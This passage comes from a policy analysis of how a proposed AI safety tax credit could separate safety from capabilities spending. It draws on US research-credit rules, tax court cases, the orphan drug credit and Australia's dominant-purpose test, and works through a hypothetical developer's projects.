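share = research activities that belong to a process of experimentation ÷ all research activities on the component

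If the share is 80 percent or more, all the research on the component passes. The company may measure the share by cost or on another reasonable basis, as long as it does so consistently. This 80 percent rule is separate from the one for individual employees' wages.

In one of the regulation's examples, a carmaker lowers the hood of an existing model to save fuel, which disturbs airflow to the engine and the cooling system. Designing and testing alternatives is 85 percent of the work. The other 15 percent involves no experiments, but it also counts. It must still be research in the tax code's broader sense and can't belong to an excluded category such as market research or routine quality control, so the carmaker couldn't add its advertising costs.

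If the component fails the tests, the company shrinks back. It applies the same tests to the most significant subset of the component's elements, then to smaller subsets, until one passes or the most basic element fails. In the regulation's example, a company that builds motorcycle engines develops a new carburetor and modifies an existing engine to take it. If the work on the engine as a whole doesn't pass, the company tests the carburetor alone, and that research may qualify. In a software example, a manufacturer installs a standard business system, which mostly involves choosing among ready-made templates, and the project fails the tests. But the manufacturer also has to write and test new software that keeps the data in its old and new systems synchronized, and that part passes.

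Shrinking back can only help the claimant, because it applies only after the whole component has failed to qualify, and the regulation bars using it to exclude research. When the carmaker's project passes at 85 percent, an IRS auditor can't shrink back to the hood and disallow the rest.

### Replacing experimentation with safety

The 80 percent rule tests whether work is experimental. It also has a very broad test of purpose, which requires the experiments to aim at better function, performance, reliability or quality rather than style, taste or appearance. A company that paints widgets in several shades of green and asks customers which they prefer fails the purpose test. Safety work and capabilities work would both normally pass, since a model that refuses to help with a crime and a model that writes better code are both improved products. Project B could therefore meet the existing 80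 percent rule without anyone asking how much of it was for safety.

The research credit's business-component rule is only an analogy for a safety credit, so Congress would have to enact a new version of it. That version would require at least 80 percent of the research on a component to be safety work.

An AI safety credit would also have to deal with work that has two purposes. The existing rule counts experiments done for a qualifying purpose, even if they also have other purposes. It made no difference that the carmaker in the example was responding to a government fuel economy requirement. In *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit accepted that a shipbuilder could intend both to fulfill a contract and to innovate. If Congress replaced the list of qualifying purposes with "reducing harm", a developer could argue that all the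 joint work in Project B had that purpose. The project would then pass easily and earn the full $50m. If the law counted only work with no other purpose, nearly all the joint work would drop out. So the 80 percent rule can't be applied to a mixed project until the law specifies how to count joint work, and that choice may matter more than the threshold.

### Applying the rule to the hypothetical developer

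To keep the example simple, we count half of Project B as safety work, which is generous because no split in the previous section's fair range gave safety more than 40 percent. We leave out the shared infrastructure and assume that all three projects go into one model. We also assume that $30m of Project B pays for something separate and purely for safety, such as a filter that screens users' questions for attempts to make weapons.

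| What the developer tests | Cost | Counted as safety | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model (Projects A, B and C) | $800m | $160m | 20% | Fails |
| Project A | $60m | $60m | 100% | Passes |
| Project B | $200m | $100m | 50% | Fails |
| The filter within Project B | $30m | $30m | 100% | Passes |
| The rest of Project B | $170m | $70m | 41% | Fails |
| Project C | $540m | $0 | 0% | Fails |

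The developer can claim $90m for Project A and the filter, which gives it a credit of $22.5m. If the law had allowed half the cost of Project B, the claim would have been $160m and the credit $40m. The other $70m that we counted as safety earns no credit because it is mixed into work that doesn't qualify. The same regulation is more lenient with software that serves both a company's own administration and outside users. The company can sometimes claim a fixed 25 percent of the cost of the part it can't separate.

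Shrinking back gives the right amount for a subsidy in Project B, because the filter's $30m equals the incremental cost of safety. Nobody has to estimate the cost of a hypothetical project to find that amount.

That happened only because the whole extra cost of safety went into one removable part, which shrinking back could isolate. In the previous section the same $30m paid for $12m of harm annotations, $8m of tests for dangerous behavior and $10m of additional computing power in the main training run. The tests are software and could probably count as a component. The annotations are harder to place, since datasets aren't on the list of things that can be components. The additional computing power only makes the training run longer, so it isn't a separate component. The developer might claim $8m or $20m for Project B, depending on whether the annotations count, and its credit for the project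 would be $2m or $5m instead of $7.5m.

The threshold does spare the IRS some arguments, because Project B fails whether safety's share is 15 percent or 40 percent. Even under stand-alone cost, the most generous defensible measure, the developer would have to show that a safety-only version would have cost at least $160m.

But near the 80 percent threshold, a dispute over how to classify $2m of work could change the credit by $42.5m. If $158m of Project B counted as safety, the project would be at 79 percent and only the filter would qualify, for a credit of $7.5m. If $160m counted, the project would reach 80 percent and the credit would be $50m.

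### Packing a component

A component that is purely safety work has room to spare. A developer can add other work to it until safety falls to 80 percent, and the whole component still qualifies:

other work allowed = safety work × 20 ÷ 80

So for each $4 of safety work, $1 of other work can also qualify for the credit. That allows up to $15m of other work in Project A and $7.5m in the filter. In total, $22.5m of capabilities work would qualify alongside $90m of safety work, adding $5.6m to the credit. The developer would collect $28.1m, which is about 31 percent of its safety spending, compared with the credit's stated rate of 25 percent.

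The existing safeguard would not prevent this. It requires the remaining 20 percent to be eligible research, which excludes advertising and routine testing but not capabilities work, the kind of research section 41 was written to reward. An auditor also could not use the shrink-back rule to remove the capabilities work. The developer would need a reason to treat the added work as part of the same component, but that may not be difficult. For example, because the filter has to run quickly and cheaply, the developer could include research on making all its models faster and cheaper to run.

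A company could add even more mixed work to the component. If the added work counts as half safety, it lowers the component's safety share more slowly, so a component with the same $90m of safety work can include $60m of mixed work. The component then totals $150m, of which $120m counts as safety, exactly the required 80 percent. The credit rises by $15m. Some of the joint work that failed to qualify as part of Project B could qualify this way.

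Congress could raise the threshold to, say, 90 percent. A developer with $90m of safety work could then include at most $10m of capabilities work, worth $2.5m in credit, but more good-faith projects would fail the test because of a little incidental product work. I would prefer to keep the 80 percent test and give the credit only for the safety share of a component that passes. The developer and the IRS might still disagree about that share, but only between 80 and 100 percent, and adding capabilities work would not increase the credit.

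### What the courts have asked for

A company that claims a tax credit has to prove that it qualifies, so the IRS can win by showing that the company's records don't establish the 80 percent, even if the IRS has no better figure.

This happened in the U.S. Tax Court's *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2019). Siemer, an Illinois flour company, had claimed credits of $122,424 and $116,246 for two years of projects, such as heating flour to reduce bacteria and testing new varieties of wheat. Its accountants based the claims on interviews, a vice president's estimates of the hours spent, and documents such as recipes and lab results. Many of the documents had no date or known author, and the vice president was the only witness who had worked on the projects. The court wanted evidence that Siemer had followed a methodical plan of forming a hypothesis, testing it, analyzing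 the results and refining it. It found none for the heat treatment project, among others. Since Siemer hadn't proved that it experimented at all, it couldn't prove that experiments made up 80 percent of the work. Siemer mentioned the shrinking-back rule but didn't say which smaller parts might pass, and the court declined to look for them. Siemer lost both credits, although the court found that it had relied on its accountants in good faith, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Case* (2019).

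*Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (U.S. Tax Court, 2021) concerned a company whose Indiana shipyard had designed and built 11 vessels of types new to it. The parties tried the case on two of them, a tanker barge and a dry dock. The company argued that it met the rule because more than 80 percent of each vessel's elements differed from those of earlier vessels. The Tax Court rejected this, and the Seventh Circuit agreed on appeal, because the rule measures research activities, not the parts of the product. A shipyard can build an entirely new part without experimenting. The Seventh Circuit also refused to follow a 2010 decision by a federal court in Texas, which had relied on novelty to allow a claim for a fast, hard-to-detect military boat. By the Seventh Circuit's reasoning, a developer couldn't meet a safety version of the rule by counting a model's new safety features.

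The shipbuilder's wage figures were no better. It claimed $609,276 for engineers, managers and draftsmen as one sum for all 11 vessels, so the court couldn't calculate a share for any single vessel. The sum rested on estimates of how much of the year each person spent on research, including 60 percent for the lead engineer, who also managed payroll, prepared bids and dealt with customers. The Tax Court had found that even if the whole sum was for experiments on the tanker, it made up only 19.6 percent of the tanker's wages. The other $2,505,491 went to production workers, whose work the Tax Court didn't count as experimental.

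The Seventh Circuit disagreed with the Tax Court on one point, holding that building a test model can itself be part of an experiment. Otherwise, it noted, a project would be less likely to pass simply because its test model was expensive. A large training run that tests a safety method is an expensive test model in this sense. If its cost could never count as safety work, research on the largest models would have little chance of passing. But the shipbuilder hadn't shown that it used the vessels to test anything. Measuring the finished tanker's capacity, for example, only checked that it met the customer's specifications.

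Parts of the vessels might have qualified. The yard had put the tanker's towing bridle and the notch where a tug attaches through several rounds of redesign. But the company had claimed whole vessels, and its records didn't separate the cost of these parts, so the court couldn't shrink the claim back to them. The company lost the entire credit and had to pay a penalty. The court advised other companies to document their research on smaller parts in case the whole product doesn't qualify. It also said that a judge may estimate a company's research expenses only after the company has proved that qualified research took place, so a company can't use an estimate to get a project over the threshold.

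Vague time records aren't enough. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Phoenix Design Group, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2024), an engineering firm had claimed credits for more than 200 projects, mostly designing heating, electrical and plumbing systems for hospitals and laboratories. The court examined three. It measured the 80 percent in hours, because the firm had provided only hours, and found many entries that said only "design", "HVAC" or "mark-ups". On one project, employees had logged 2,924 of 12,671 hours without noting whether the work was mechanical, electrical or plumbing. The firm also failed to show what its engineers hadn't known at the start of each project and how they had investigated it. None of the three projects qualified, and the firm owed penalties.

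The most recent of these cases went somewhat better for the claimant. In *George v. Commissioner*, the U.S. Tax Court (2026) considered a poultry producer's claims for trials of vaccines, feed additives and a new breed of chicken. Consultants had prepared the claims after the fact, linking about $63m of feed over three years to particular trials and calculating credits of about $4.5m. They left out wages because dividing them between research and other work would have taken more effort than it was worth. The quality of the evidence varied a lot. For the breed trial, the company had raised the new chickens beside a control group of its usual breed, given each group a separate code in its records, and obtained a university's analysis of the meat. For a trial meant to find the lowest effective dose of a vaccine, it had no record of the dose each flock received.

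The court allowed some trials, rejected others for lack of evidence, and imposed no penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Tax Court Memorandum Decision Awards Limited Research Tax Credits* (2026). It limited the credit to 6 percent of the allowed expenses because the company couldn't prove what it had spent on research in earlier years. The consultants had assumed that research made up 10.23 percent of supply costs in those years, the same share as in the years of the claim. A safety credit based on growth in safety spending would create the same problem, especially at the start, when developers would need to know how much they had spent on safety before they had any reason to record it.

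Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, contrasts the mathematical approach in *Little Sandy Coal* with the focus in *George* on records made at the time of the work. A developer would need records that connect a cost to a particular piece of safety work, and enough of them to calculate a share.

*George* also shows how the ordinary credit can treat a joint cost. According to KPMG (2026), the court ruled that a company can count the full cost of raising test chickens as a research expense. The company didn't have to divide the cost of feed, even though feed produces both a test result and a chicken. If a safety credit followed this approach, a developer that used a $100m training run to test a safety method might claim all $100m, even if the run also produced a model it planned to sell.

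Better records would have helped all these companies, but a joint training run has no true percentage to record. The developer has the burden of proof, so it would normally lose unless the law included a rule for joint work.

### Leaving compute out of the calculation

The phrase "cost or other consistently applied reasonable basis" leaves a company some choice, and for AI that choice could decide the result. The Seventh Circuit left the cost of supplies, such as a shipyard's steel, out of the 80 percent calculation because the rule measures activities. The court had no reason to consider rented computing power, but a developer could argue that its cost should be left out for the same reason.

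Suppose a component uses $8m of safety staff, $2m of capabilities staff and $90m of computing power, of which only $10m serves safety. Safety makes up 80 percent of the staff cost, so the component passes if the test uses that measure, and the developer claims all $100m and receives a $25m credit. The component would fail a test based on total cost, of which safety is only 18 percent. Hours worked, the measure in *Phoenix*, would have the same weakness as staff cost because they also leave out computing power. A safety credit that used the 80 percent rule would therefore have to measure the safety share by total cost, including computing power.

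### A model, a training stage or a safeguard?

The company chooses the component when it files its return, and the IRS or a court may reject that choice years later. The regulation starts with whatever the company sells or uses, but people can easily disagree about which of the smaller parts make up the "most significant subset".

The whole model is the obvious component to test first, because it is what the developer sells. It would almost never pass, since safety would be less than a tenth of the total at the ratio Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate.

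Engineers tend to organize AI work by training stage, such as post-training, and Project B is defined that way. *Phoenix* suggests that a stage is the wrong unit. The firm in that case asked the U.S. Tax Court to shrink back by engineering discipline, by stage of the design process or by employee. The court accepted disciplines because the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems are parts of what the firm designed. It rejected stages because engineers worked on several systems in each stage and often carried one system through several stages. It rejected employees for a similar reason. Stages of AI work overlap in the same way. Post-training improves a model's coding as well as its refusals, and safety work also includes removing dangerous material from the training data before post-training and monitoring the model after release.

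Shrinking back within the model itself is no easier because, unlike an engine's carburetor, a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests isn't a separate element with its own cost.

A new training method is more likely than a stage to qualify as a component, because a component can be a process or technique. A developer that invents a way to make models more honest could claim the cost of the experiments used to develop it. The regulation treats a product and the process for making it separately, so the claim should normally exclude the cost of using the finished method to train the next commercial model. That boundary would be hard to enforce when the developer is still testing the method on the commercial model, and here *George* would help the developer.

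Separate safeguards fit the rules best. A filter, a monitoring system or a set of tests for dangerous behavior has its own code, and often its own staff and computing jobs. Treating a safeguard as its own component could also let more safety work qualify after a model's release. The ordinary credit excludes research on a component once it is ready for commercial use, and debugging falls in that category under the eCFR text. If the model is the component, much of the work of fixing safety problems after its release wouldn't count. A new safeguard for the same model would be a new component, so research on it could qualify until the safeguard itself was ready for commercial use.

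Some valuable safety research has no business component. Siemer's wheat project failed to qualify partly because the company was only finding out which varieties breeders had to offer and wasn't developing a particular product or process. A team that studies how often existing models deceive their users, or why they do, could have the same difficulty. Project A might be 100 percent safety work and still not qualify if its aim was to understand models in general. A safety credit would need to accept research that leads to published knowledge instead of a product, particularly since the memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation would require claimants to publish.

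If only separable safeguards reliably qualified, putting a filter around a dangerous model would earn a 25 percent credit, but training the model to be less dangerous might earn nothing, because the cost of that work can't be separated from the cost of the rest of the training. Developers might then choose the filter even where changing the model would improve safety more.

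## Could each project be classed as wholly safety or wholly capabilities?

Even with the 80 percent rule, a developer has to work out what share of a project is safety work. Congress could avoid that by having an agency class each project as wholly safety or wholly capabilities. The developer would then get the safety credit for all its spending on a safety project and none of its spending on a capabilities project.

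This works well for Projects A and C, which are easy to classify. For Project B, either all $200m counts or none does, so the classification changes the credit by $50m.

On incremental cost, safety added $30m to Project B, so the project should earn a credit of $7.5m. Classing it as capabilities would therefore give the developer $7.5m too little, while classing it as safety would give $42.5m too much. The error is smaller if the agency classes a project as capabilities whenever safety's true share of the cost is below half. Across forty small mixed projects, the errors in each direction might roughly cancel out, but with one $200m project they can't. The developer also decides where one project ends and the next begins.

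### Purpose, team or register

The law could class projects by purpose. Nearly all post-training would qualify if any safety purpose were enough, and almost no mixed project would if safety had to be the only purpose. A main-purpose test falls between these, but someone has to decide what "main" means. Safety is not the main purpose of Project B if the test is cost, since safety's fair share of the cost is between 15 and 40 percent. The answer is less clear if the test is motive. The developer could truthfully say that it would never release a model without this training, so the main purpose of the whole project is to make the model safe enough to sell. That purpose is both safety-related and commercial, and most of the evidence about which mattered more would be documents the developer wrote itself.

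A ring-fenced team has its own staff, managers, budget and computing account. The credit covers everything the team spends, so no one has to judge the motive for the spending. If the developer moved Project B's $12m of harm annotation and $8m of safety tests into the team that runs Project A, it could claim $80m of spending and receive a $20m credit. The $10m of extra computing power would stay outside the team because it is part of the main training run.

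A separate legal entity would have its own accounts and contracts, but it would probably rent computing power from its parent. Companies with the same owner can charge each other almost any price. If the parent charged $40m for computing power that cost it $20m, the credit would rise by $5m. The ordinary research credit deals with this by treating companies under common control as one taxpayer and generally ignoring payments between them. A safety credit would need the same rule, which would leave the separate entity with little advantage over a separate team.

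Under advance registration, the developer describes a project and learns its class before spending the money, so it can't wait until the end of the year and then claim a safety purpose for whichever project cost the most. The orphan drug credit, section 45C of the tax code, combines this timing with a purpose that people outside the company can check.

### The orphan drug credit

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model their safety credit on the orphan drug tax credit. Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He hopes a safety credit would do the same when a research director assigns the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. He also points to the hundreds of orphan drugs approved in the decades after the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. But the credit was only one of that law's financial incentives, so we can't tell from the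 approvals how much it achieved by itself.

A company asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to designate its drug for a particular rare disease, usually one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. The credit then covers human clinical testing for that disease. In a ruling on one company's drug, the IRS said the testing must come after the designation and before the FDA approves the drug for marketing. The rate was 50 percent at the time. Congress has since cut it to 25 percent, the rate that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for AI.

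The FDA handles the medical question and leaves the dates and costs to the IRS. Neither agency has to determine the company's main motive, because the number of patients is a fact external to the company.

A designation covers one drug for one disease, and the same drug may also treat a common illness. The statute counts testing only to the extent that it relates to the designated use. If the company runs separate trials for the rare disease and the common one, each has its own patients and bills, so the costs are easy to separate. A single trial for both is a shared cost that has to be split, and the number of patients is an obvious basis for splitting it. If 300 of 1,000 patients have the rare disease, 30 percent is a reasonable share. Project B's training run is harder to split because it is a joint cost, with nothing comparable to patients to count.

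Some research would qualify for both the orphan drug credit and the ordinary research credit. A company can't claim both for the same dollar, but a dollar it claims under the orphan drug credit can still reduce its ordinary credit in later years. In *United Therapeutics Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (U.S. Tax Court, 2023), a biotechnology company had $42,062,405 of research expenses for its ordinary credit in 2014, after leaving out the testing it claimed under the orphan drug credit. It had also left such testing out of its average for the previous three years, which gave an average of $22,605,492 and a credit of $2,799,129. The court agreed with the IRS that the testing had to be included in the earlier years, which raised the average to $49,257,244 and cut the credit to $1,586,474.

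A similar rule would make it less profitable to class Project B as safety. Suppose the developer rents its processors and all $200m would otherwise qualify for the ordinary credit. If it claims the safety credit, it gains $50m but gives up 14 percent of $200m, or $28m, so it is $22m better off before any adjustment to its deductions. The $200m enters the three-year average in both cases, so the effect on later years is the same. If the developer owns its processors, only the $60m of staff costs could have earned the ordinary credit, so it gives up $8.4m and is $41.6m better off.

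### What could take the place of the disease?

Outsiders can identify a rare disease, and companies neglect it because it has few patients. AI safety has no obvious equivalent. Narotzki notes that drug research also has clear regulatory endpoints, while measures of AI safety are still developing.

The eight research areas listed by Americans for Responsible Innovation are the most readily available candidates, but they are too broad because customers already pay for some of them. A credit for all eight would be like an orphan drug credit for heart disease, which already has many patients and plenty of commercial research.

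A better equivalent would be a specific hazard that the market gives developers little reason to address. One example is help with making a biological weapon, since few customers would pay more for a model that refuses to provide it. A technical agency such as NIST could keep a list of hazards, and a developer would register a method for use against one of them, just as a drug company gets a designation for using one drug to treat one disease. Interpretability could then qualify as a way of detecting deception but not as a way of finding out why a model makes mistakes in spreadsheets. The agency would have to update the list as models changed, which is harder than counting how many patients have a disease.

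Reward hacking would be hard to classify, because fixing it helps customers as well as improving safety. The agency could limit the designation to forms of cheating that customers are unlikely to notice.

Designation would work for Project A and the filter in Project B. It wouldn't settle the rest of Project B, because the agency would have decided which purposes qualify but not how much of the joint training run served them.

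The end date is also less clear for AI. Orphan drug testing stops qualifying once the FDA approves the drug for the use being tested. Release would be the natural cutoff for an AI model, but developers keep training and correcting models afterward, and some hazards become apparent only then.

### Australia's dominant-purpose test

Australia's research tax incentive includes a purpose test that might suit joint training runs better. The incentive covers "core" activities, which are experiments meant to produce new knowledge, and "supporting" activities, which must relate directly to a core activity. The dominant purpose of a supporting activity must also be to support the core research if the activity produces goods or services, relates directly to producing them, or belongs to a category that can't count as core, such as market research or compliance with legal standards.

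The Australian Treasury's *Tax Laws Amendment (Research and Development) Bill 2010* explains that the stricter test applies to work that companies are more likely to do for normal operational reasons. PwC's *"Dominant Purpose" test in the R&D Tax Incentive* describes the dominant purpose as the "ruling, prevailing or most influential" one. An activity can pass even if it also has a commercial aim, but being necessary for the research is not enough by itself.

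For a safety credit, the core activity would be a safety experiment, and training a model for sale would count as producing a good or service. In the earlier example, a $100m training run tests a safety method and also produces a commercial model. Following *George*, the developer might claim all $100m. Under the Australian test, it would probably get nothing for the run, because its main reason for spending the money was to have a model to sell. Giving nothing is closer to the right answer for a subsidy, since the developer would have paid for most of the run anyway. If the developer trained a model only to test the method, the whole cost could qualify.

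A dispute over a failed coal project shows how hard it can be to identify a dominant purpose. Moreton Resources built a pilot plant in Queensland to test turning coal into gas underground. The plant failed in March 2010 and contaminated the groundwater. The state ordered Moreton to shut it down and later limited the company to decommissioning, rehabilitating and maintaining the site. Moreton claimed the environmental monitoring and cleanup it did from 2012 to 2014 as supporting activities.

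The government department that runs the incentive argued that Moreton's dominant purpose was to obey the state's orders. A tribunal had rejected Moreton's claim in 2018, but Moreton won a rehearing in the Federal Court of Australia (*Moreton Resources Limited v Innovation and Science Australia*, 2019). In 2022 the tribunal decided that the dominant purpose was to support the original experiment, which had partly tested whether the plant could operate without harming the environment. It found that the monitoring and cleanup had no other purpose, according to *AAT Decision*, the department's summary of the case.

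Even if the tribunal was right about the purpose, the result is poor for a subsidy, because Moreton had to clean up the site whether or not it received a tax benefit. An AI developer could make a similar claim if a regulator ordered it to investigate its model after an accident and that model had been part of a safety experiment. A safety credit that used this test should therefore exclude work that a law or an official order already requires.

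### Fewer decisions, made earlier

The hypothetical developer would need only three classifications, with no estimate of what Project B would have cost without its safety work. A technical agency could classify the projects, leaving the IRS to check costs. In Australia, a government board similarly decides which activities qualify, and its findings bind the tax commissioner. Under the Australian Government's *Industry Research and Development Regulations 2011* (2011), a finding can cover activities that a company has not yet carried out and can state the years for which it binds the commissioner. With a similar finding, an AI developer would know before starting a $200m project whether it qualified.

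Registration alone provides much less certainty. In *Coal of Queensland Pty Ltd v Innovation and Science Australia* (2021), a mining company applied in April 2013 to register work from the tax year that ended in June 2012. The board registered the work, but decided after a review in 2015 that none of it qualified. The company lost its final argument in the Federal Court of Australia in April 2021, almost nine years after the tax year ended.

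Research may also change direction after an early decision has classed it as safety work. An interpretability project may begin as a search for deception and turn out to be most useful for fixing ordinary product failures. If the decision still applies, the credit pays for capabilities work, but if any change cancels it, developers can't rely on it. A reasonable compromise is for the decision to last as long as the work matches its description, with a new application required after a substantial change. Someone would still have to check for such changes.

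### Bundling, paper teams and built-in safety

Developers could try to add capabilities work to a project that qualifies. If "main purpose" means more than half of the cost, Project A could include almost $60m of capabilities work alongside its $60m of safety work and still qualify. That would nearly double its credit, to $30m. The 80 percent rule would allow only $15m of capabilities work.

Merging projects could be worth even more to the developer, and the agency would again have to argue about percentages. If the developer combined Projects A and B, safety would make up 35 percent of the cost on the incremental measure, and the merged project would not qualify. On stand-alone cost, safety would make up 54 percent, so all $260m would qualify and the developer would receive $65m instead of $15m.

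Australia deals with bundling by judging activities instead of whole projects. According to *Software development activities and the R and D Tax Incentive*, a government guide, claimants have to describe specific research activities within their software projects. In one case, Coal of Queensland presented its surveys, drilling and laboratory tests as part of a project to develop a new way of mining and processing coal. A tribunal found that this work was ordinary exploration, and the Federal Court of Australia accepted that the tribunal was right to look at the year's activities rather than the project as a whole. The company also argued that the early work supported more innovative work in later years. The court rejected this because the company came up with the later approach only after the early tests gave disappointing results.

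The same concern arose in an earlier dispute, in which the regulator thought two coal companies were trying to present ordinary mining as research, according to Swanson Reed's *Rix's Creek Pty Limited; Bloomfield Collieries Pty Limited v Innovation Australia*. Judging each activity separately makes such relabelling harder, but it requires more decisions, which removes part of the reason for classifying whole projects. Project B's main training run is a single activity, so the agency would still have to accept or reject all of it.

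A ring-fenced team raises a different problem, because a developer could rename its post-training group the "safety team" without changing anyone's work. Arbel doubts that developers would devise elaborate schemes for a modest subsidy, but renaming a team takes almost no effort. The law could require the team to exist before the tax year starts, with its own budget and a record of transfers in and out. That would stop late changes, though an auditor would still need to check what the team did. If the separation is real, safety researchers may have less influence on a model because they work apart from the people who train it.

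Classification would also exclude from the credit safety work that developers build into ordinary training. If Project B counts as capabilities, its $30m of additional safety spending earns no credit, while a separate $80m safety project would earn $20m. The developer would still combine the work, because doing so saves $50m. But if combining saved less than $20m, the developer would do better to separate the work, and the credit would pay for duplication.

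Congress could reduce this loss by letting developers register the removable parts of a mixed project. In Project B, the harm annotations and safety tests could count as two separate safety activities and earn $5m in credit. The remaining $10m of computing power would earn nothing, so the developer would lose $2.5m in credit. That is a small loss for avoiding an argument over the whole training run, but other projects could lose more. If the developer had spent the entire $30m on a longer training run, it would have nothing to register and would lose the full $7.5m.

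## Can staff costs be split by recording time?

Staff account for $60m of Project B's $200m. Payroll records show what each person earned but not what they worked on, so the developer also needs some record of their time. The ordinary research credit already divides wages this way. Under the Treasury regulation on wages, the IRS's *§1.41-2. Qualified research expenses*, an employee who does both qualifying and other work counts in proportion to time:

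qualifying wages = total wages × time actually spent on qualifying work ÷ total time worked

A company can use another method if it can show that the method is more appropriate. A safety credit could keep the formula and count only safety work as qualifying.

Recording time would suit people who move between separate tasks, such as an annotator who compares answers for harm in the morning and for arithmetic in the afternoon. It would suit an engineer much less well if all her work on the reward model serves both safety and capabilities.

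### Timesheets, certificates, estimates and interviews

The regulation doesn't require a particular kind of record. Companies and universities mainly use the four kinds in the table below. To compare the costs of these records, suppose that Projects A and B employ 200 people who earn an average of $500,000 and work 1,800 hours a year. An hour of their time costs about $278.

| Method | What it records | Who vouches for it | Staff time it uses |
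|---|---|---|---|
| Daily timesheet | Hours by task, entered at the time | The employee, often with a supervisor | About $1m a year, at five minutes a day |
| Certificate every six months | Each person's percentage for the period | The employee or a manager | About $56,000, at half an hour each time |
| Manager's estimate | A percentage for each team member | The manager | About $22,000, for 20 managers spending four hours each |
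| Interviews after the year ends | What selected staff remember | Often the consultant who prepares the claim | About $22,000, for 40 people spending two hours each, plus the consultant's fee |

The timesheets cost $1m, far more than the other methods, but this is affordable next to the $15m credit. That credit would come from Project A's $40m of staff costs and the $20m that Project B spent on staff for harm annotation and safety tests. A bigger problem is that busy people often fill in a week of timesheets on Friday afternoon, so the daily entries are estimates from memory.

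A manager knows what she assigned to each person, but not necessarily how long it took. Interviews are the weakest method because they take place when the company already knows how much a higher safety percentage would increase its credit.

Examiners can check any of these records against documents the company wrote for other reasons. The IRS's *Audit Techniques Guide* (2005) recommends payroll records, job descriptions, performance evaluations, calendars and appointment books. It also recommends interviews to fill gaps, and statistical sampling where there are too many employees to check. Performance evaluations may be the most useful for a safety credit. If an engineer's annual review praises her only for raising the model's score on coding tests, the developer will struggle to present her as a safety researcher. The guide also warns examiners not to rely on job titles alone, which would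 matter if a developer renamed its post-training group the safety team.

### Whose pay counts

The ordinary credit covers supervision by researchers' immediate managers, but not by more senior managers, even those who are scientists. It also covers direct support, such as a clerk's work compiling research data, but not general services such as payroll and cleaning. Under the same rules, a safety credit would cover the manager of a team that tests for dangerous behavior, but not the head of research that manager reports to.

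Pay in AI often includes a lot of stock, which is hard to split using time records. Wages that count for the ordinary credit include bonuses and some gains on stock options. According to the IRS guide, the gain enters the calculation in the year the employee exercises the option, but whether it qualifies depends on the employee's work in the year the company granted the option.

Suppose a researcher receives stock options in 2024 while working on interpretability. She moves to capabilities work in 2025 and exercises the options in 2028 for a gain of $4m. If a safety credit used the ordinary credit's rule, her employer could claim $1m in 2028, three years after she last did safety work. The employer would also need a record of how she spent her time in 2024, before the credit existed. Congress could avoid this by leaving stock out of the credit or by limiting the pay that counts for each hour.

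### The employee 80 percent rule

If at least 80 percent of an employee's wages for the year go to qualifying services, all of that employee's wages count. If the share is lower, only the wages for qualifying services count. The test applies to each employee separately, so a company can't average it across a team.

Under the employee rule, the remaining 20 percent doesn't have to be research, whereas the 80 percent rule for business components requires the remaining work to be eligible research. The employee rule also overrides the ban on foreign research. In an official example in the eCFR, a scientist works partly in a US laboratory and partly at a test station in Antarctica. The company normally has to leave out the wages for the work in Antarctica, but it can include them if the scientist meets the employee 80 percent rule.

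The two 80 percent rules could compound. Suppose an engineer on $500,000 spends 80 percent of her time on a component, and 80 percent of the work on that component is for safety. The component passes, so all her work on it qualifies. That work makes up 80 percent of her time, so all her wages qualify too. But if her own work has the same mix as the component, only 64 percent of her time went to safety:

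0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64

Her employer would claim $500,000 for $320,000 of safety work. The credit would be $125,000 instead of $80,000, or 39 percent of the actual safety cost rather than the advertised 25 percent. If a passing component earned credit only for its actual safety share, as the section on business components recommended, the employer could still claim $400,000 for her, because the employee rule would round up her time.

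Like the component rule, the employee rule creates a cliff. At 79 percent, the employer can claim $395,000 of this engineer's pay, and at 80 percent, the whole $500,000. The extra 18 hours a year, or about 25 minutes a week, add $26,250 to the credit. No examiner could reliably find an 18-hour error in a year of timesheets.

The definition of total time can also move someone over the threshold. The IRS guide excludes sick leave from the calculation. Suppose an employer pays someone for 2,000 hours, including 200 of sick leave, and she spends 1,440 hours on safety. That is 72 percent of her paid hours but 80 percent of the hours she worked.

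The rule is convenient for ordinary research because a company doesn't have to track every meeting and training course. For a safety credit, the other 20 percent of an employee's time could be capabilities work, which developers do plenty of and have a financial incentive to claim. Congress should leave the rule out, or raise the threshold to about 95 percent so that it covers only incidental tasks.

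### What courts do without time records

Missing time records don't automatically defeat a claim for the research credit. In *United States v. McFerrin* (2009), the government sued to recover a refund it had paid to the owner of a Texas chemical company. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit sent the case back, holding that if the company had done qualifying research, the trial court should estimate the cost from testimony and other evidence, including what employees knew about the work.

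In *Suder v. Commissioner* (2014), a maker of telephone systems had no timesheets for its developers, but the Tax Court accepted its estimates of their time after hearing from people who knew the work. However, the court found the chief executive's pay unreasonably high and allowed only part of it. AI developers with very highly paid researchers could face the same limit.

A court doesn't have to make an estimate if the company gives it too little evidence to base one on. The Fifth Circuit held this in *Shami v. Commissioner* (2014), which concerned the pay of senior executives at a hair-care company.

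The same weakness decided *Moore v. Commissioner* (2023). A scoreboard manufacturer had included its chief operating officer's pay in its claim. He took part in product development, but the company had no records to show how much of his time went to directly supervising or supporting research rather than running the business, so the Tax Court allowed none of his pay. In *Betz v. Commissioner* (2023), the Tax Court found that a company that designed air pollution equipment hadn't proved that it experimented, and that customers had funded some of the work, so even perfect timesheets wouldn't have saved the claim.

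In the newer cases described earlier, the engineering firm in *Phoenix* (2024) had timesheets, but they were too vague to support its claim, and the poultry producer in *George* (2026) didn't claim any wages.

*McFerrin* therefore helps a company that can prove it did the research but not exactly how long it took. If a developer claimed for Project B, its engineers could probably give a fair account of how many weeks they spent on the reward model, but a court would also need a rule for how much of that time to treat as safety work, and the engineers couldn't supply one from memory. In addition, most of the largest US developers are based in California, where appeals go to the Ninth Circuit, which isn't bound by decisions of the Fifth and Seventh Circuits.

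### Schemes that already pay by the hour

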